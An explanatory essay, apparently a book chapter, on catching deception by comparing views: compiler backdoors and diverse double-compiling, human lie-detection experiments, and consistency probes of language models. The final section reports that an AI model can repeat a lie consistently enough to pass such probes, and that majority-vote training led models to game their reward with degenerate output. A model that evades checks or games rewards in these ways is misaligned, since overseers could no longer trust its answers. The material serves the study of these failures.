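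Attackers have since used simpler versions of the idea. In 2015, some persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit added malicious code to the developers' apps, and the security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 of them.

### Diverse double-compiling step by step

The obvious comparisons do not expose a compiler like Thompson's. If a tester uses the suspect compiler to compile its own source, the result will match the original whether the compiler is clean or corrupted. If the tester uses a different compiler, the result will almost certainly not match even if both compilers are clean, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions.

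In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way round this in a few sentences online. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it into a full method. It involves four programs and two sets of source code:

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| cA | The suspect compiler, as a finished program |
| sA | The source code that supposedly produced cA |
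| cP | The "parent", the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA |
| sP | The parent's source code, often an older version of sA or identical to it |
| cT | A second compiler, which the tester trusts |
| stage1 | A new version of the parent, which the tester makes with cT |

The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Repeat the process that supposedly produced cA, and check that the result is identical to cA. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but a failure shows that the tester lacks some information about how cA was made.
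2. Use cT to compile sP. The output is stage1.
3. Use stage1 to compile sA. The output is called stage2.
4. Compare stage2 with cA, bit by bit.

The files stage1 and cP contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of sP, so they should do the same thing and produce identical output when they compile sA.

If the parent was corrupted and inserted a backdoor into cA, the results will differ. The tester made stage1 without the corrupted parent, so stage1 does not contain the hidden instructions and stage2 does not contain the backdoor.

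### What the proof assumes

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if stage2 and cA are identical, then cA is an accurate translation of sA. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler cT translates sP correctly and has no hidden code that affects the test. It could be malicious in other ways without spoiling the result.
- The tester has the right source code, and sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly.
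- The computers that run the test, the program that compares the files and the tools that fetch them are all trustworthy for this purpose.

A separate proof shows that a clean compiler will always pass if further assumptions hold. The parent must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input, and cA must have been made the way its supplier described. A compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail the test even if it were clean.

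In this test, a match is stronger evidence than a mismatch. A compiler can be millions of bytes long, so two versions will not match by chance. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but the cause is often harmless, such as a missing setting.

A backdoor that copies itself into later compilers takes skill and a lot of extra code, so a programmer is unlikely to write one by accident, and two programmers are even less likely to write the same one. Separately written programs often failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but Wheeler argues that those programmers were making honest mistakes on the same difficult task.

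An attacker could corrupt cT, but the hidden code in cT would have to affect this test in exactly the same way as the code in the suspect compiler. The attacker would also have to guess which compiler the tester will use. The tester can choose one after the attack, repeat the test with several, or write a simple one and keep it secret. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one way in.

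A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. If the source contains a backdoor, the compiler will too, so someone still has to read the source. For example, the test would not have caught the XZ backdoor of 2024, which an attacker put into a published source package. An attacker might also add malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and remove it from the next. The next version could still be corrupted if its makers built it with the bad one, even though its source would look clean. Wheeler's safest remedy is to repeat the test on every release before anyone compiles with it.

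### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC as the trusted compiler. The files did not match at first, for two reasons unrelated to tampering. A bug made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary in some cases. The compiler also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the other two, so their values could vary. Once Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems, the results were identical.

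Only one of the demonstrations involved a corrupted compiler. Another researcher, Goerigk, had written two small compilers for the Lisp programming language, one clean and one that copied itself in the way Thompson had described. Both compiled a mathematical function correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source code, but the corrupted one altered a login program. Wheeler's method produced a file that matched the clean compiler and differed from the corrupted one. The differences showed that the corrupted compiler contained code for recognising the login program, which no clean compiler would need.

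The third demonstration showed that the method can work on a large, widely used compiler. Attempts to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, had failed because the project had not kept all the information needed to rebuild it. Wheeler built a new copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with a compiler from Intel, which could not easily compile three newer versions of GCC. The results again differed at first, because GCC's build instructions had failed to recompile one component and the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, all the files matched, including the main one, which is 6,247,750 bytes long. The test covered only the C compiler, and Wheeler assumed that the operating system and several supporting tools could be trusted.

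Others have since used the method on GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building the whole Guix operating system from source. They compiled it on three Linux systems with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical results each time. Wheeler welcomes this as probably the first publicly acknowledged use of the method by anyone else, but says it increases confidence only to a limited extent. The three versions of GCC have a common history, and the three Linux systems share many components, so the same hidden code could have affected all of them.

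### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling works only if a compiler's output can be recreated exactly. A build, the process of turning source code into a finished program, is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical file. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because they may record the time or the name of the build folder, as GCC did in Wheeler's test, or omit details that someone else would need.

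Reproducible builds are useful even without a second compiler. If a company publishes a program and its source code, an outsider can rebuild the program and compare the two files. If they differ, someone may have tampered with the company's version. This check could reveal attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where malware on the build system inserted a backdoor. The source code looked normal, but a build on an uninfected machine would not have contained the backdoor.

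However, rebuilding a program with the same compiler does not expose a corrupted compiler. Everyone who uses it gets the same backdoor, so their files match even though all of them are compromised. Diverse double-compiling addresses this by using a second, different compiler.

Some projects have adopted reproducible builds. Users of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, can rebuild the entire system and check it against the published version. The messaging service Telegram offers reproducible versions of its apps, although in 2021 this was still somewhat experimental. Checking the iPhone app was especially hard, because Apple encrypts the apps in its store and outsiders can't easily extract the files to compare.

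Reproducible builds let people check whether binaries, which are finished programs, match their source code. A supplier's promise that a build is reproducible provides no protection unless someone does this check. Cox wrote in 2023 that even for open-source systems, "approximately no one checks that the distributed binaries match the source code". One careful checker who publishes the results can help many users.

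Recent work has tried to reduce how much software users must trust before they can build anything. GNU Mes helped halve the amount of precompiled code that Guix needs to start, and its developers eventually want to start from source alone. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which starts instead from the standard command language of Unix-like systems. This could make hidden code easier to find, because people can read shell commands directly, although they still need a program to run them.

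### Trusting the clean view

An attacker can defeat any of these methods by corrupting the clean view so that it matches the suspect one. GhostBuster relies on its CD, Flatley's method on the Ubuntu partition, VMwatcher on the monitor and Wheeler's test on cT. Moving trust to the clean view still helps if that view is easier to protect. The machine being examined can't alter a CD, whereas an intruder might reach a second partition on the same disk. The compiler cT has to compile only one program and can be slow, so it can be simple enough for someone to inspect thoroughly.

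Getting a clean view of a compiler can depend on having a clean view of the operating system. Wheeler warns that a corrupted operating system could supply a clean copy of the compiler whenever someone reads the file, but run a different one. The test would then pass because the tester had examined the wrong program. As with a rootkit, the tester can solve this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another system.

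The evidence that these methods work comes mainly from tests on samples that researchers already had. The main exception is Wang and Beck's scanner, which found infections on working machines. Wheeler's method caught the one corrupted compiler in its demonstrations, but that was a small compiler its author had written as an example of the attack. Such tests cannot show how often an attacker who knew about the comparison would evade it.

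The hardware that runs this software is much harder to compare. Finished programs can be checked for an exact match, but even untampered copies of a chip differ in many tiny defects. Contracts may also bar chip designers from seeing the full design of parts they buy from other companies, so they don't know exactly what a clean chip should look like. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor sabotaged in a way that a single employee at a chip factory could have carried out. Three years later, researchers in Switzerland and the United States described an X-ray technique that might eventually let designers compare a whole chip with its plans without damaging it.

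## Laboratory experiments: catching human liars by comparing accounts

Two honest accounts of the same evening rarely match exactly, whereas two clean scans of the same disk should. An interviewer who compares accounts therefore has to distinguish discrepancies caused by lying from those caused by ordinary memory. Psychologists test whether this is possible by arranging events and asking volunteers to lie or tell the truth about them. Because the researchers arranged the events, they know who is lying.

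Watching how someone behaves is little help in detecting lies. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of many earlier studies in which people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Experience does not seem to help much either. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police officers with an average of almost 22 years' service questioned mock suspects in any way they liked. The officers judged 56.7% of the suspects correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing.

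### Four kinds of consistency

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) distinguishes four comparisons an interviewer can make. Suppose a suspect claims to have spent Friday evening in a restaurant with a friend.

- Within-statement consistency is how well the parts of one account fit together. It is low if the suspect describes taking the bus to the restaurant and later mentions parking the car.
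- Between-statement consistency is how well the suspect's account on Monday matches the same suspect's account a week later.
- Within-group consistency is how well the suspect's account matches the friend's.
- Statement-evidence consistency is how well the account matches what the interviewer knows from elsewhere, such as a card payment that the suspect made in another town that evening.

When there is no outside evidence, the liar and any accomplices supply both of the views that the interviewer compares.

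Researchers also have to decide what counts as a discrepancy. If only one of the friends mentions dessert, their accounts overlap less but don't contradict each other. *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* points out that researchers still haven't agreed on how to classify inconsistencies and score them differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

Honest people often add and drop details when they repeat an account. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which Gilbert and Fisher asked people to recall the same event twice. Details in both accounts were 95% accurate, details dropped from the second were 93% accurate, and details added to it were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were rare and only 49% accurate. If an interviewer treats every new detail as suspicious, most of the details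 they suspect will therefore be true.

### Why liars can be as consistent as honest people

The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, which holds that liars may be about as consistent as honest people when questioned repeatedly, or more so. Many people, including police officers, believe that liars contradict themselves and honest people don't. But liars know that contradictions look bad, so they prepare a story and try to repeat it. Honest people expect the truth to be convincing, so they prepare less and reconstruct the event from memory each time someone asks, which makes their accounts vary.

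Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) compared ten honest pairs with ten pairs who had made up an alibi, interviewing each person twice. Individual liars and honest people were equally consistent from one interview to the next. Lying partners agreed with each other more than honest partners did, and the honest people introduced more new details.

Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003) asked 120 students to judge whether suspects were lying. Students who received many statements did no better than those who received fewer. To explain their judgements, students most often cited how well the suspects in a pair agreed, but this and the other cues they used did little to distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

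### Questions the liars did not expect

Liars can prepare answers only to the questions they think of in advance. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed pairs of people about a restaurant lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs were telling the truth. The interviewer began with general questions that liars would expect, then moved on to ones they probably wouldn't, such as where the closest diners were in relation to the front door and the pair's own table, and in what order the two had discussed the topics they mentioned. Finally, each person had to draw the layout of the restaurant.

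Lying pairs agreed as well as honest ones on the expected questions, but less on the unexpected ones. Bennett and Bennett's *Say It. Draw It. Act It* (2009), a lawyer's blog post about the experiment, reports that 80% of the liars but only 60% of the honest people were correctly identified from their agreement about the positions of things. The drawings correctly identified 75% of the liars and 80% of the honest people.

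The method resembles questioning provers who cannot confer, except that two honest people may give different answers. They may disagree about where the nearest diners sat, for example, because neither was paying attention. *Come lie with me* (Sakrisvold, 2022) found that both honest and lying pairs agreed less about details that stood out less, and that the drop was considerably larger for honest pairs. A good question should therefore be about something that people who were there would remember but that liars would not think to discuss. Liars are less likely to have prepared answers about obscure details, but honest people are also less likely to remember those details.

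Vernham and colleagues report that several later experiments with adults and children supported the method, but *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes an experiment in which it failed. The participants were planning to install either a virus or a harmless program on a computer, and researchers asked about their plans before they could act. Unexpected questions produced longer answers, but the liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than the honest ones. This experiment did not compare two people's accounts, so it is more relevant to unexpected questions in general than to the restaurant result.

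When a suspect has no partner, the interviewer can ask for the same information in two forms. Earlier experiments had shown that liars' drawings matched their spoken descriptions less well than honest people's. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, investigated whether this was caused by drawing itself or by switching from one form to the other. According to Masip and colleagues, the switch was the key factor. Someone who remembers a room can describe it or draw it, while a liar may have memorised only a description.

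### A surprise second interview

Liars can repeat a story more easily if they expect to need it again. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) designed an interview to make repeating a story difficult. They had 24 people carry out harmless tasks with an experimenter, while another 24 committed a mock crime. Everyone then had to convince an interviewer that they had done the harmless tasks. Before the interview, the liars could ask the experimenter anything about those tasks, and they asked mostly about the main events.

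The interviewer asked 16 short questions. Half were about the main events, such as what the first task was, and half were about minor details, such as the number of chairs in the office. The interviewer held a stopwatch and warned that slow answers could be a sign of lying. A week later, the suspects unexpectedly had to answer the same questions again. The liars were less consistent than the honest people and gave more evasive answers, such as "I don't remember".

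The interviewers judged only 54% of the suspects correctly. None of them interviewed the same suspect twice, so they could not compare the answers. In the 2018 study, Masip and colleagues gave transcripts of both interviews to 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers. Some judges could decide in their own way, and others had to follow a particular rule. One group received the correct answers to the questions.

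| What the judges used | Students' accuracy | Police officers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between the two interviews | 65% | 60% |
| Consistency on questions about the main events | 74% | 72% |
| Their own judgement | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers together | 88% | 93% |
| The correct answers | 99% | 99% |

Judges without instructions did better than those who had to count matching answers. One problem with counting matches is that a suspect who says "I don't remember" in both interviews counts as perfectly consistent. The combined rule instead treats a repeated evasion as a sign of lying.

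The 99% in the last row comes from comparing the suspects' answers with facts that the liars did not fully know. Investigators could sometimes do the same with an alibi in a real case. For example, if a suspect claims to have been watching television, the police can find out what was on.

The results for the judges who followed rules are probably too optimistic. These judges classified suspects by counting consistent or evasive answers, but their cut-off scores were ones Masip and colleagues had calculated from the same 48 suspects, and might work less well on new people. A liar who knew the rule could also invent an answer instead of claiming not to remember.

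### Keeping the evidence back

Police often start an interview by telling the suspect what evidence they have, which lets a liar make up a story that fits it. Hartwig used a mock theft to test keeping the evidence back until the end. Guilty volunteers took money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent volunteers visited the same shop on an errand that required touching the briefcase. In both cases, the interviewer had witness statements placing the suspect in the shop and the suspect's fingerprints from the briefcase.

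The evidence was true of every suspect, so only their reactions to questions about it could separate the guilty from the innocent. When the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, guilty and innocent suspects contradicted it equally rarely. When the interviewer revealed it at the end, the guilty more often than the innocent left out the shop and the briefcase or denied having been near them. Observers who watched late-disclosure interviews judged 61.7% of suspects correctly, compared with 42.9% for those who watched early-disclosure interviews.

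Hartwig then gave 41 police trainees about three hours' training in what researchers call the strategic use of evidence, while another 41 had none. The trained interviewers learned to proceed in three steps:

1. Ask for a free account without mentioning the evidence.
2. Ask specific questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime, the interviewer might ask whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like and where it was that day.
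3. Reveal the evidence only at the end.

Each trainee questioned one suspect in another mock theft. The trained interviewers were right 85.4% of the time and the untrained ones 56.1%. The trained group believed 17 of 20 innocent suspects and 3 of 21 guilty ones, while the untrained group believed 12 of 21 innocent suspects and 9 of 20 guilty ones. With only 41 judgements, the trained interviewers' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%, but even 72% is well above the untrained group's 56%.

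The liars did not know what the interviewer knew, so admitting to having been in the shop might incriminate them and denying it might expose them. Innocent suspects mostly just described what they had done. A liar can avoid both risks by assuming that the interviewer has evidence, admitting to having touched the briefcase and inventing a harmless reason. Some criminals prepare for questioning. Vernham and colleagues describe an al-Qaeda manual that police in Manchester found in 2000, which tells members to practise answers to likely questions. But it also tells them to keep to their cover story even when the interrogator shows them evidence against it, which would produce the contradictions that a trained interviewer looks for.

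Later versions of the technique reveal a single piece of evidence in stages. *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a murder in a villa, where police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a wine glass. The interviewer might first mention information that the suspect was in the city, and only later the villa and the fingerprints. A liar who sticks to a denial contradicts the evidence, while one who changes the story each time contradicts their own earlier statements.

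Li and colleagues also tried a cheaper way of training interviewers. Of 78 laypeople, some received only instruction, some also practised on suspects played by a language model, and some received no training. Each then questioned a human mock suspect. Both kinds of training led interviewers to draw more contradictions out of liars. Those who had practised judged suspects more accurately than those with no training, but their advantage over those who had only received instruction was not robust. The simulated suspects followed rules that made them lie in the way the theory predicts, so practising on them may not prepare interviewers for liars who behave differently.

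### The combined results of 52 studies

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports a separate meta-analysis, or a statistical combination of earlier results, for each of the four comparisons. Together, these analyses cover 257 measured differences between liars and honest people, from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants.

The differences are expressed as Hedges' g, which puts studies with different scoring systems on one scale. It is the average consistency of honest people minus that of liars, divided by the standard deviation (how much people within each group vary), with a small correction for studies with few participants. If honest people average 7 out of 10, liars average 6, and the standard deviation is 2, g is about 0.5.

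The value of g also indicates how useful a cue could be. Suppose half the suspects are lying, and the scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves of the same width. An interviewer who sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages will then be right with the probability in the third column.

| Comparison | g | Accuracy from this cue alone | Evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
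| Within one statement | 0.22 | 54% | Weak |
| Between statements by one person | 0.05 | 51% | Favours no difference |
| Between members of a group | 0.39 | 58% | Inconclusive |
| Between a statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 75% | Extremely strong |

The small difference within statements came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. For repeated statements by one person, the data were almost ten times as likely if liars and honest people were equally consistent as they would be if the two groups differed. The repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis predicts this similarity. Masip and colleagues did find a difference, but only after taking several steps to stop liars from rehearsing.

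The uncertainty about groups is unsurprising because individual experiments have found opposite results. Lying pairs agreed more than honest pairs about their prepared alibis but less when unexpectedly asked to draw the layout of a restaurant, so we can learn little about either kind of interview from an average over both.

Comparing two accounts that the liar controls therefore reveals little unless the interviewer can disrupt the liar's preparation. Comparing an account with evidence the liar doesn't know about reveals much more, and the meta-analysis found the largest differences between liars and truth-tellers when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually.

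### Outside the laboratory

Even the large effect for evidence may be an overestimate. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) also found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when interviewers disclose it late or gradually. But it warns of small-study effects, meaning smaller studies tended to report larger differences. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

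Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, also point out that in many experiments each judge assesses a series of statements and can learn what is normal for that series. A police officer usually has one suspect and nothing to compare them with. This criticism applies to the people who read Masip and colleagues' transcripts, since each judged 12 suspects, but not to Hartwig's trainees, who judged only one. Brennen and Magnussen consider unexpected questions unready for practical use. They think the best general advice currently available is to let the suspect give a free account, then disclose the evidence late and gradually.

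Mock suspects are usually students with little to lose, and the crimes are simple. Hartwig's experiments used only a few pieces of evidence, and nobody checked whether the effects of the training lasted. About half the suspects were guilty, which may not be true elsewhere. Suppose interviewers as accurate as Hartwig's trained group question 1,000 people, of whom 100 are lying. They would identify about 86 of the liars but wrongly accuse 135 honest people of lying, so most of the people they accused would be honest.

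Innocent people can also contradict good evidence because they have forgotten a visit to a shop or confused two days. And the evidence itself can be wrong. In 2000, police in Michigan charged three teenagers with murdering a worker at a pizza restaurant. Two had confessed, but other people said all three had been at a party miles away. The police believed the confessions and did not take the witnesses seriously. The two withdrew their confessions, saying the police had coerced them, and spent more than six months in prison before the real killer confessed.

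## Experiments on language models: asking the same thing in different ways

A language model usually can't remember earlier sessions, unlike a suspect, who remembers the first interview during the second and can repeat the same story. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change between sessions, and a new session contains no record of earlier ones unless the software around the model supplies it. An investigator can therefore ask the same model the same question in a hundred separate sessions, and the model can't adjust its answer in one to fit its answers in the others.

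The sessions resemble provers who can't confer, but they all run on the same weights, so comparing them can only reveal errors that vary from one session to another. Some variation comes from chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The investigator can produce more by changing the question.

### Four kinds of probe

A consistency probe is a set of questions whose answers are linked by logic or meaning, so some combinations of answers must contain an error. The simplest kind is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting how many answers agree. This takes little effort, but the same wording may trigger the same mistake every time.

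A paraphrase probe rewords a question but keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked models whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports would fall below 50% by 2035, and then whether its contribution to worldwide exports would drop under 50% before 2035. Even here, "by 2035" and "before 2035" may not mean quite the same thing, so an honest forecaster could give slightly different answers.

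A negation probe asks about an event and its opposite. For example, the probabilities that women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 and that they will make up half or less must add up to 100%. This probe can catch a model's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, which a paraphrase probe would miss.

Other probes check a model's answers against logical or probabilistic constraints. For example, the men's 100 metres world record can only get faster, so a model that predicts a slower record for 2032 than for 2028 must be wrong about at least one of those years.

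### A forecast that guarantees a loss

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that it will rain on Saturday (A) and a 0.5 probability that the home team will win (B). The Fréchet bounds, which earlier limited how often two views could both be wrong, also limit the probability that both events happen:

max(0, 0.6 + 0.5 − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(0.6, 0.5)

The answer must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the model gives 0.3, its forecasts are consistent, though they may still be wrong. If it gives 0.55, they are inconsistent, because rain and a win can't be more likely than a win alone.

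A bettor could turn this inconsistency into a certain profit if the model had to buy or sell tickets at prices equal to its probabilities, with each ticket paying $1 if its event happens. The bettor would sell the model a ticket on "A and B" for 55 cents and buy one on B from it for 50 cents, which would leave the bettor 5 cents ahead before the weekend.

| What happens | Bettor pays out on "A and B" | Bettor collects on B | Bettor's total profit |
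|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and a win | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| A win without rain | $0 | $1 | $1.05 |
| Rain without a win | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The model loses money whatever happens, but the bettor still doesn't know which forecast is wrong. Lowering the joint probability to 0.5 would remove the inconsistency, and so would raising the probability of a win to 0.55.

### Early tests on chess programs and forecasts

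Fluri and colleagues wanted to find errors in systems that outperform the people checking them. Their clearest example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. A novice can't judge whether Leela's rating of a position is right, but can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning.

Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

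Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random testing also missed many failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures by using an algorithm that altered positions to make the inconsistency worse.

They also tested forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

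| Probe | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor on the probe based on this rule, but much better on the others.

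Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times to find out how much of the inconsistency was due to chance. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

They then told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The instruction made the forecasts more consistent under negation, but not in general.

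### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency would be more useful if it showed which forecasters to trust before anyone knew the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this by checking forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules of logic and probability. The questions were about events that had already happened, but too recently for the models to have learned the outcomes in training.

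They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. In their version, prices move against the bettor with each trade, so small inconsistencies yield very little profit. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check. The forecasts of 50% and 55% in the example above would score about 0.0025 and pass. Some tolerance is reasonable because a forecaster may answer 48% in one session and 50% in another. Even with this tolerance, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

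They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The negation check was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. All ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher than the correlations between the Brier score and errors on a general knowledge test (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the relationship may therefore exist because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

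Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting the inconsistencies. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. For example, it would change forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite to about 45% and 55%. These add up to 100%, but the adjustment adds no information about the event. The system's forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything.

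### Adding an irrelevant sentence

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) left the question unchanged and put a sentence before it that was on the same general topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They call stability under such changes cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

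The researchers tested 16 models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and ten more models on one of the six. For each question, they collected 30 answers to the original version and 30 to versions with an added sentence written by GPT-4.1. To check that these sentences did not give away or contradict the answers, they compared the number of correct answers with and without the added sentences on a statistics benchmark. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models.

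They then compared the two sets of answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers to the original question, y and y′ are two answers to the altered one, k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average. The formula compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. If adding a sentence makes no difference, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

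In the Buckingham Palace problem, 317 people visited on one day and 295 the day before, and the model has to find the difference. Suppose it answers 22, which is correct, in 90% of sessions with the original problem, and 612, the sum, in the other 10%. When a sentence is added to the problem, it answers 22 in 60% of sessions and 612 in 40%. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers to the original problem match with probability 0.82, two answers to the altered problem with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and MMD is about 0.42. The largest possible MMD with this k is √2, so dividing by √2 to get a scale from 0 to 1 would give a distance of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.7. For longer answers, Wu and colleagues used similarity measures suited to the task.

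MMD measures how much the answers shift between conditions, not how much they vary within each one. A model that guessed between 22 and 612 equally often in both conditions would therefore appear almost perfectly consistent, although repeated sampling would reveal the guessing.

### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

Wu and colleagues judged each method mainly by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A method that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5. The share of answers a method classifies correctly also depends on the cut-off and on how common errors are, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that the method classifies 90% of answers correctly.

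| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrase | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
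| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest average on every benchmark, but it never led repeated sampling by more than 0.08. The gap was larger between the three methods that compare answers and asking the model how confident it is, which was barely better than chance.

The statistics benchmark shows how much C3's performance depends on the questions and the model. C3's AUROC there ranged from 0.493 for GPT-4.1 nano, no better than chance, to 0.793 for the largest Llama model. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models tended to answer wrongly but consistently, and suggest that these questions trigger shared misconceptions.

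### Errors that stay the same

These probes detect unstable answers, which are more often wrong. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) used entropy to measure the spread of one model's answers. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and it averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. A model that doesn't know an answer often gives several different guesses.

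However, some models are consistently wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how often they gave the same answer to paraphrased questions. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but among models with up to 15 billion parameters, they tended to be less accurate (−0.51).

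A falsehood, whether a mistake or a lie, passes all of these probes if the model repeats it consistently and it fits the model's other answers.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use agreement to train a model without knowing the correct answers. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question several times, and the training process rewards answers that match the most common one.

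Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Repeated sampling gives a warning, because only half the answers agree. If majority-vote training then makes the model give that wrong answer nearly 100% of the time, repeated sampling no longer gives a warning, because nearly all the answers agree.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, observed this in small models answering multiple-choice questions. During training, the model settled on one answer to each question, and on hard questions that answer was often wrong. When two answers started with almost equal probability, chance in the first few rounds helped decide which one won. In the sets of questions used for 300 steps of training, one answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and no other answer overtook it on any of them.

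Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers can even create new errors. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that majority-vote training initially improved a model's mathematics about as fast as training on correct answers. On one set of problems, accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the model's answers rose sharply. The model had begun producing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered "0" to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the right answers, but its final answers all agreed, so it earned the full reward.

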